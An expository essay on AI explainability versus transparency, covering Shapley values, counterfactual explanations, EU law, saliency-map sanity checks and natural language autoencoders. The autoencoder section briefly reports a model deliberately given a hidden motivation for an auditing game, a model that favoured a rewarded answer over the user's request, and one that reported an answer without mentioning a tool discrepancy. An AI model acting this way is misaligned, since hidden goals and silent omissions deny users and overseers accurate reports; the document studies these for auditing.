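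Calculating Shapley values exactly means considering every combination of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so practical versions use samples. Lundberg and Lee also compared the results with people's intuitions about simple cases. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Participants' own divisions agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or another method. This suggests that people find this way of sharing credit natural, at least for very simple models.

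The uniqueness theorem doesn't define what it means for an input to be "absent", and the observational and interventional versions in the earlier example differed in how they defined it. A list of credits also hides how inputs work together. The applicant learns that income added 40 points and savings 20, but not that each adds more in combination with the other.

### Counterfactual explanations

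A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. In the example that Wachter and colleagues give, a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that it would have lent to them on £45,000. The ideal version makes the smallest change that works. To find it, the method searches for an altered input *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

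where *x* is the original input and *y*′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues measure distance as

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for input *k* and the median. Suppose this is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings. An extra £15,000 of income is then a distance of 1.5, and an extra £4,000 of savings is a distance of 2. If either would reverse the refusal, the method reports the change in income. This measure also tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

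The choice of distance measure strongly affects which counterfactuals are found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for the smallest change in inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. With an unscaled distance, one student needed a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. When they scaled each input by its spread, the same student needed a grade-point average of 2.9 and a better exam score. For black students, the counterfactuals included a change of race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race did not affect the prediction.

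A counterfactual shows how the output would change if an input changed, and using Shapley values to predict this can give the wrong answer. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 55 points and refuses an applicant who has a high income but no savings and scores 30. With savings, the applicant would score 60 and get the loan. Adding the 20 points that the Shapley value credited to the earlier applicant's savings would instead predict a score of 50 and another refusal.

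However, a true statement about the model can still be bad advice. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. "With asthma, your predicted risk would have been lower" would be a correct counterfactual, but no reason to treat asthma as protective. Advice can also help people improve a score without improving what the score measures. For example, borrowers can lower their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, but this doesn't make them more able to repay.

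In images, the same kind of search can also find changes that are too small for people to see but make a classifier give a completely different answer. Wachter and colleagues therefore think counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them for images.

### The comparison with human explanations

These methods explain a model's outputs without showing how it works internally, and several philosophical arguments defend that choice. One argument is based on the fact that humans have none of the three levels of transparency that Lipton distinguishes. Lipton says that if humans are interpretable at all, it is because they can explain themselves afterwards.

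But people can give false reasons, as the employers who cited "originality" did. They don't always intend to deceive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* mentions people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the cause was their handedness. Lipton's point therefore shows that people accept this kind of explanation, but not that they are right to rely on it.

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) gives a reason for accepting explanations produced after the fact. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that listeners form their own thoughts in response to what a speaker communicates, rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. A speaker explains something unclear by reformulating it to suit the listener's question, without revealing any mental or neural process. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object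 or elaborate. Esposito concludes that a machine can explain itself in the same way, with different reformulations for different users, while its workings remain opaque.

This describes well how explanations work in conversation, but an explanation can succeed in conversation and still give the wrong reason for a decision. If the bank says "low income" when the model used only the postcode, the applicant can understand, object and send in payslips without affecting the outcome. Users may not notice the problem either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. Esposito wants users to be able to verify and contest what the machine has done, which requires at least that the reformulation accurately describe how the decision was made.

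Esposito also takes up an argument by John Zerilli and co-authors, who suggested in 2018 that demands for transparency apply a double standard. People expect an algorithm to reveal the process behind its conclusions, but they let a human official give reasons without showing how their brain reached the decision. If those reasons are good enough from the official, the argument goes, comparable reasons should be good enough from a machine.

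There are reasons to hold AI systems and human decision-makers to different standards. Oh (2024) points out in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that researchers can systematically examine an AI system's internal states, which they cannot do with a human mind. It isn't unfair to ask for this evidence about AI systems when it is unavailable for people. A single model may also make the same mistake in millions of cases, whereas many separate officials are less likely to make the same mistakes. Still, the charge of a double standard has force against anyone who would reject a well-tested model because it is opaque and then give the decision to a person whose reasons nobody checks.

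### Understanding through approximations

Another defence accepts that post-hoc explanations are partly false but holds that they can still be useful. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that philosophers of science traditionally require every part of an explanation to be true, and argues that opaque models cannot meet this condition. But understanding can come from representations that are only "true enough" for a purpose. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but passengers can use it as long as the lines, stations and connections are right. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

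Researchers have recovered the whole algorithm of a small network that does clock arithmetic, so the claim that a true causal explanation is impossible in principle now looks too strong. For large models, though, any explanation that a person can follow will probably have to be a simplification.

The usual reply is that passengers know what a subway map distorts, while people who receive a local approximation may not know where it fails. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) stresses that such approximations are accurate only for a particular "slice" of the model. Páez largely agrees and asks that an approximation fit the model well enough, come with clear information about its limits and be easy for its intended users to understand.

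Páez also doubts that LIME and similar tools provide much understanding by themselves. A user who changes a few inputs and watches the outputs can form only a weak generalisation about what will happen next. To reason properly about other cases, the user needs some grasp of the whole model, just as understanding global warming requires knowing how the atmosphere works and not only that greenhouse gases are to blame. Páez therefore supports approximate models that show how a system works, and considers them necessary for understanding its individual decisions.

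Oh defends post-hoc methods more broadly, but for scientific research. Scientists often use a model only as a means to understand the phenomenon it predicts. Explanations of its outputs can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then test. Oh calls the standard these explanations must meet "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that researchers state openly.

The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes, in which researchers used explanation methods on models that analysed images of pancreatic tissue. The best model gave most weight to nerve structures and to alpha and delta cells. This was surprising because research on the disease usually centres on insulin-producing beta cells. The explanations also led the researchers to measure how far fat cells lay from the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes,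 even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass index.

The example makes a good case for explanations as a source of ideas. But the evidence for the finding about fat cells comes from the measurements, which would support it just as well if the explanations had misdescribed the model. A borrower who is refused a loan has no such independent test, because they want to know how the model treated them. Oh excludes generative models from the argument and leaves open how to measure whether an approximation is good enough.

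### Legal rights to an explanation

Legislators have mostly asked for reasons that the affected person can use. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. Saying that the applicant fell short of the required score isn't enough, and official guidance says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

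For years it was unclear whether European Union law gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions such a right only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Its binding text entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues concluded that the regulation contained no legally binding right to explanation.

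A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might only need to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

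The ruling supports the view that people need an intelligible account more than a complete description of the mechanism. But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. A company that reports the output of LIME or a similar tool has to be confident that the output accurately describes how the decision was made, which may require examining the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's provision, it can also apply when a human makes the decision based on the system's output. It applies only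 where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, but did not propose a new date for Article 86. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, postponing the classification rules would make it harder to tell who can rely on it in the meantime.

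French law requires more of public bodies. Since 2016, citizens have been able to ask what data was used in an algorithmic decision about them, what the parameters were and how they were weighted, and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision. A points system could easily meet this requirement, but it is hard to say what a useful answer would be for a neural network with billions of weights.

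### Checking outputs instead

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that most users would be better off without explanations of black boxes. Doctors have safely prescribed the painkiller acetaminophen for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. In the same way, experts in each field could test an AI system's outputs, certify its performance and keep checking it after release. Ordinary users would rely on those experts, as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists.

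Part of the argument is that explanations can fail when users need them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw a biased model's predictions along with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations were therefore a poor safeguard, although the study doesn't show that they caused the fall.

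A more abstract part of the argument is less convincing. According to this part, an incomplete imitation of a black box needs another model to explain how the two are related, that model needs another, and so on without end. But people can use a subway map without a second map to explain it, as long as they know what it leaves out. Similarly, tests can measure how often an imitation disagrees with the original.

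Checking outputs is a better way to establish whether a system is reliable overall than explaining individual decisions. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistical analysis to reveal systematic bias better than such explanations. But a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot check those refusals against what happened. And evidence that a system performs well on average is little help to an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts, while a short, accurate list of reasons could reveal the mistake at once.

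## The case that the division does not hold

Critics of the division deny that methods sort neatly into transparency, where rule lists and circuits seem to belong, and explainability, where LIME and counterfactuals seem to belong. Work on circuits, like LIME, usually begins after training. Many tools for explaining outputs use a network's gradients or activations, and any description of a mechanism leaves out details to suit a reader. If these objections succeed, transparency and explainability differ at most in degree.

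Lipton accepted part of this from the start. He put questions about parameters under transparency, but noticed that researchers also use post-hoc techniques to try to find out how much particular parameters matter. A researcher can therefore start with a finished model, as in post-hoc work, and still ask how it works.

### Explanations that come after training

In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for neural networks that process language, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) define post-hoc methods by when they are applied. They contrast these with "intrinsic" methods, which rely on a design that makes at least part of the model interpretable. Timing matters to them for accountability, because after a model has caused harm, a court may need an explanation of that model, and it is too late to build a more interpretable one.

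Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc by this definition, and Moshkovitz and colleagues also classify it that way. Like LIME's, its results are simplifications for human readers. For example, the line of trigonometry that describes the clock-arithmetic network is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

Both observations are correct, but when an explanation is produced doesn't determine what it describes. Suppose a clerk applies Rudin's rule list to a defendant and afterwards notes which rule produced the prediction. The note is post-hoc and also states the mechanism. Running LIME on the same list would also give a post-hoc explanation, but as a weighted sum, which the list never calculates. A post-hoc explanation can therefore disagree with an intrinsic one, which is why comparing them is useful. Madsen and colleagues suggest making this comparison on the same model, because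 agreement would support both explanations.

Timing would also split Gao and colleagues' project in two, because they made their models sparse during training and searched for circuits afterwards.

### Explanation methods that read the internals

Post-hoc methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. In the survey by Madsen and colleagues, SHAP only has to run the model, some saliency methods need its gradients, and certain probes for grammatical structure need full access to the network. All of these count as post-hoc, so access to a model's internals cannot separate transparency from explainability.

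Gradients show why access to a model's weights is a poor guide to whether a method provides transparency or explainability. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. Software calculates it from the weights, working backwards through every layer, but a person who could only run the model could estimate the same number. If raising a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the score for "husky" from 0.700 to 0.703, the gradient is about 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3. Using the weights is much faster because it gives the gradients for all the pixels at once. The resulting saliency map still describes how the output responds to the input and leaves out the steps in between.

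Other methods do use their access to learn about the network's internals. When software explains a diagnosis by retrieving the tumours that produce the most similar activations, it provides evidence of how the network represents those cases, which nobody could get from the outputs alone. Lipton nevertheless listed this method as post-hoc.

Authors disagree about where such methods belong. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) compared several versions of the division. Preece and co-authors kept "post-hoc" for methods that do not draw on a model's internal state, so by their definition a display of a network's layer activations belongs with transparency. Lipton had listed visualisations of what a network has learned as post-hoc. Adadi and Berrada instead divided methods by whether they deal with the process behind an output or only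 the output.

This makes the division an unreliable way to classify methods. It is less of a problem for the distinction between the questions people use those methods to answer. For example, a picture of what a neuron responds to still answers a different question from a patching experiment on the same neuron.

### Levels, audiences and idealisations

Even researchers who set out to describe a mechanism must decide which aspect to describe. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, using examples mostly from scientific software.

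- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out. Climate scientists can lose it by adding "kludges", local fixes that keep a large model working but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists once implemented the same calculation in two standard software packages, and by comparing the results they uncovered coding errors that their field had not known about.
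- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

Any of these kinds of transparency can exist without the others. Someone with a small network's weights could trace an image through every neuron, and so know how the code produced the answer, without being able to state the rule the network had learned. Creel therefore recommends aiming for whichever kind a task requires.

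This scheme puts two standard post-hoc methods under transparency. One is a visualisation technique that Google researchers used to find out which features an image classifier associated with dumbbells. The generated pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, which suggested that the training images rarely or never included a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed something about the training data and the trained network that was not apparent from correct classifications.

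The other is LIME, which Creel counts as a gain in functional transparency, but this is harder to accept. Creel defines functional transparency as knowing which algorithm a program runs, and grants that the original system never builds LIME's linear model. In the bank example, changing a setting changed LIME's sum but not the model, so the sum cannot be the model's algorithm. LIME does show how the score responds to changes around one case. That can expose a strange dependence, such as a diagnosis of short-sightedness that relies on toe injuries, but many different algorithms could respond the same way.

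Mechanistic interpretability also depends on human choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best explanation of a network depends in two ways on the interpreter.

Transparency depends on the interpreter's concepts and assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, describe an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. The software learns the list without human labels, but anyone who uses the method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. If a network stored some concepts in another way, the method could miss them.

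The best explanation also depends on what the interpreter wants to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add, crediting the researcher Nora Belrose, that people must also choose how to measure precision.

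These arguments show that no single description is best for everyone, but not that a description's truth depends on the reader. The short formula for the car detector in InceptionV1 left out the neurons that detect car bodies. An engineer who wanted to modify the network would need to know about them, while a newcomer would not. The weights determine whether windows at the bottom of the picture lower the detector's activation, whoever reads the description.

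A related argument starts from Páez's point that an explanation can be partly false and still useful. Some philosophers defend LIME as an idealisation, a model that deliberately distorts its subject, as many scientific models do. Mechanistic work also idealises. When Gao and colleagues tested a circuit, they froze the rest of the network at its average activation, which never happens in normal use. The two kinds of account may therefore differ only in how much they distort.

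But an idealisation's distortions must not mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looked for a way to separate legitimate idealisation from deceptive explanation. A qualitative analysis found that leading feature-importance methods, the family that includes LIME and SHAP, failed as idealisations, as did counterfactual explanations. Sullivan suggests ways they might be fixed. Gao and colleagues could check one of their own simplifications by using the bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that the complete model then made.

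### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that converts a model's activations into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). This tool is much harder to classify. It reads the model's internal states, which suggests transparency, but a second language model writes the English, much as in the verbal explanations that Lipton classed as post-hoc.

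An autoencoder compresses data and then rebuilds it. Here the compressed form is a passage of text.

1. Run the model under study on some input and record the activation *h* at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. Give *h* to the verbaliser, a copy of the model that receives the activation in place of a word and writes a passage of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the passage alone to the reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer where *h* came from. It produces a new activation, *ĥ*.
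4. Compare *ĥ* with *h*.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction was (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If errors of this size were typical, and always guessing the average gave a squared distance of 0.4, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.8. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

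The loss does not reward true or even readable passages. To get readable ones, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which brought the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for passages that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, with a penalty to keep its writing from drifting too far. In early experiments without the descriptions, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the variance explained kept rising.

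A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a passage is faithful, since the two copies might share a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so the passages seem to convey most of their information through their ordinary meaning.

#### Rabbits, mice and a white jacket

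The researchers used a couplet to test whether the passages describe anything that affects the output. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The passage for the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the passage, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ, which stands for the edit. Subtracting also cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share. They then added this direction to the model's activation at that single token:

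new activation = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited passage had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures.

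The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passages and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

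These experiments support particular claims in the passages, but other claims are false. The passage about the rabbit contained a claim that passed a causal test, but it also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic gives this quotation as an example of an invented detail, and anyone could refute it by reading the prompt, which contained nothing like it.

Researchers call such inventions confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of confabulation that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about its details. One passage about an extract on Korean history, for example, cited a historical source that the extract did not mention. Claims that recurred in the passages for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting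 false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying single claims.

All these checks concern claims about the input text, which a reader can compare with the text itself, but claims about what the model is planning cannot be checked this way. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out, and then describe it as if the activation had contained it. A sparse autoencoder is less able to do this because its operations are much simpler, though it may miss information that the network does not store as a simple sum.

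Even a perfectly accurate passage would describe only one internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it would not show how the model combines information across layers or which algorithm it follows. Knowing that a model represents "rabbit" as a rhyme contributes to transparency, but it does not show how the model found the rhyme or how it builds a line that ends with it.

The passages can still be useful when some of their details are wrong. Researchers have used them to investigate strange behaviour in early checkpoints of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also tested them in an auditing game, for which its researchers gave a version of Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders, and less than 3%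 of the time with other tools alone.

#### Activation oracles

A verbaliser produces a general description, which may not cover what the reader wants to know. An activation oracle answers a researcher's specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Developers train oracles on questions whose answers they know from the original text. In one example, an assistant had earlier instructions to bring up quantum mechanics, and the oracle had to describe how the assistant engaged the user.

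The wording of a question can lead an oracle to a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles and found that slightly rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether a model has represented the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible reply from the question alone, so an unprompted passage that mentions Russian is better evidence.

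Oracles read a model's activations, and they also resemble the conversational explanations that Esposito described, which reformulate something to suit the listener's question. Neither fact establishes whether a given answer about the model is true.

### What a claim is tested against

The division can still hold despite these objections if it separates claims instead of methods. Whether a claim about transparency is true depends on the internal causes of an output, while whether an explanation works for a reader depends on what that reader can do with it. Lipton hinted at this when he wrote that researchers can show directly that a model satisfies a form of transparency, whereas those who offer a post-hoc explanation should set an objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

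Ayonrinde and Jaburi define more exactly how to test an explanation against a model's internal causes. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

The clock-arithmetic network shows the difference. There are 144 ways to add two numbers on a 12-hour clock, so a table of 144 answers would reproduce the behaviour of a perfect network. If the network had learned trigonometry, the table would be behaviourally faithful but would misdescribe the mechanism. Unlike the table, the trigonometric account also predicts the damage that Nanda caused by disabling parts of the network.

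Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the neural network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces a continuous chain of causes, and is falsifiable. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains that a falsifiable explanation yields testable predictions. The requirement to refer to real things excludes "epistemic" explanations, which help people understand or predict a model but may refer to things that don't exist in it. The requirement to concern the network itself excludes readings of a chain of thought, even though that text is both an output and part of the computation that leads to the answer.

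Matching activations is an incomplete test because the result depends on the inputs. The two loan models from earlier, each small enough to be a single neuron, have identical activations on the bank's records, so the test cannot tell them apart on those inputs. In a large network, nobody can list all the inputs that would separate two rival accounts.

Testing whether an explanation is useful requires people, or whoever else will rely on it. Madsen and colleagues distinguish "human-grounded" tests, which measure whether an explanation helps people with a simple task, from "application-grounded" tests, which measure whether it helps in the real setting, such as whether doctors who see the explanations save more patients. An application-grounded test should also compare the explanations with ones that humans provide. They recommend combining these tests with "functionally-grounded" ones, which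 measure how accurately the explanation reflects the model. They expect a trade-off, because more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately.

The division between revealing internal causes and being useful leaves out accurate claims about a model's behaviour, which can support either aim without achieving it. For example, the statement "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is about behaviour. Running the model on the altered application shows whether the statement is true, but not how the model gets from income to the decision or whether the applicant can use the information. LIME's weighted sum also has to match the model's behaviour.

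For natural language autoencoders, this approach replaces an argument about labels with several experiments. Steering tests whether a represented rhyme affects the next line, and the auditing game tests whether the passages help an investigator. The passages could help an investigator and still include false details such as the white jacket. A successful steering experiment would not show that auditors can make good use of the passages.

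Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a case in which they treated a passage as a hypothesis and tested it against internal causes. Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The passages suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers then drew up an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. In the graph, features for an answer ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's answer.

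The table uses the same approach for six methods. Five of them work after training and three need access to the internals, but neither fact determines how to check their results.

| Method | What it explains | Access needed | When people apply it | How to test whether it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The whole model | The rules | During design and training | Work through the rules by hand and compare the result with the program's output |
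| LIME | Outputs for inputs close to one case | Inputs and outputs | After training | Compare the weighted sum with the model's outputs on new variations of the case |
| Counterfactual explanation | How a change of input would alter one decision | Inputs and outputs | After training | Run the model on the altered input |
| Saliency map from gradients | How sensitive one output is to each part of the input | Gradients | After training | Change the highlighted parts slightly and measure the output |
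| Activation patching | Which components cause the difference between two outputs | Permission to read and replace activations | After training | Predict the effect on new pairs of inputs, then patch them |
| Natural language autoencoder | What one activation represents | Activations, and copies of the model to train | After training | Edit a claim, steer with the difference and check the result with an independent method |

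## Whether explanations match what the model computes

Researchers cannot compare an explanation with reasoning they cannot see, so they set up cases in which they already know part of the answer. Some scramble a network and check whether the explanation changes. Others plant a concept inside a model and ask the model about it, or trace a calculation with separate tools and compare what they find with the model's own description.

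### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They took image classifiers, including a version of Inception trained on ordinary photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top layer down, until nothing from training was left. They redrew the saliency maps after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

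Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network was scrambled. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last layer where the network still keeps track of positions in the image. Guided Backpropagation failed this test. It calculates gradients backwards through the network and sets the negative ones to zero along the way, which gives crisp pictures that people tend to like, but its map of a small bird looked almost the same for the trained network and the scrambled one. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

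In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. Their network memorised the shuffled labels well enough to get more than 95% of the training images right, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. It had not learned to connect the shape of a digit with its name, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

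The saliency maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of them closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model and no training data. Anyone judging the maps by eye would therefore have approved of a method that ignored the network.

Two other methods gave mixed results. The first multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. The second, integrated gradients, averages each pixel's gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's brightness. The effect of scrambling the network on the first method can be illustrated with a row of four pixels.

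| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, because multiplying by zero removes everything else. The signs are reversed, so the pixel that counts for the answer in one map counts against it in the other. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The outline of the bird stayed visible through several rounds of scrambling, while the correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost at once.

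*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results by showing that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, maps for almost any two networks may look alike simply because both highlight that object. The paper therefore used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. When that object was a cup of espresso, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network, while the maps for the comparison networks highlighted the other region too. Both methods passed this version of the test, so the result did not favor either one.

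The follow-up still accepts that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on that network. But the reversal makes the 2018 paper's conclusion about Guided Backpropagation less secure than its conclusion about judging maps by eye. Failing the test also makes a method useless only for some purposes, and passing shows only that its maps depend on the network, since nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

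### Methods that disagree with each other

If several methods correctly describe the same mechanism, their explanations should be compatible. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on tabular data, text and images. The methods often chose different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the model's score. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper had met such conflicts at work. There was no agreed way to resolve them, and people often used the method they knew best.

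Some disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. Suppose a bank gives one point for every £1,000 of savings up to £10,000, and nothing for savings beyond that. An applicant with £20,000 scores 10 points. The gradient is zero, because another £1,000 would add nothing. Integrated gradients multiplies the savings by the average gradient on the way up from zero. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the credit is

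20 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 10

Both numbers are correct. The savings are worth 10 points compared with having none, and saving more would not help. An applicant given only one number, labelled "importance of savings", cannot tell which of these it measures.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proved in 2022 that eight common explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model to the black box around an input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood of the input they use and how they measure error. No method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood, so users have to decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method.

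### What a list of credits leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which first appeared in 2022. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy", means that the credits and a baseline add up to the output. Linearity means that adding two models together also adds their credits. The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising one feature's value would raise the score. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the credits cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

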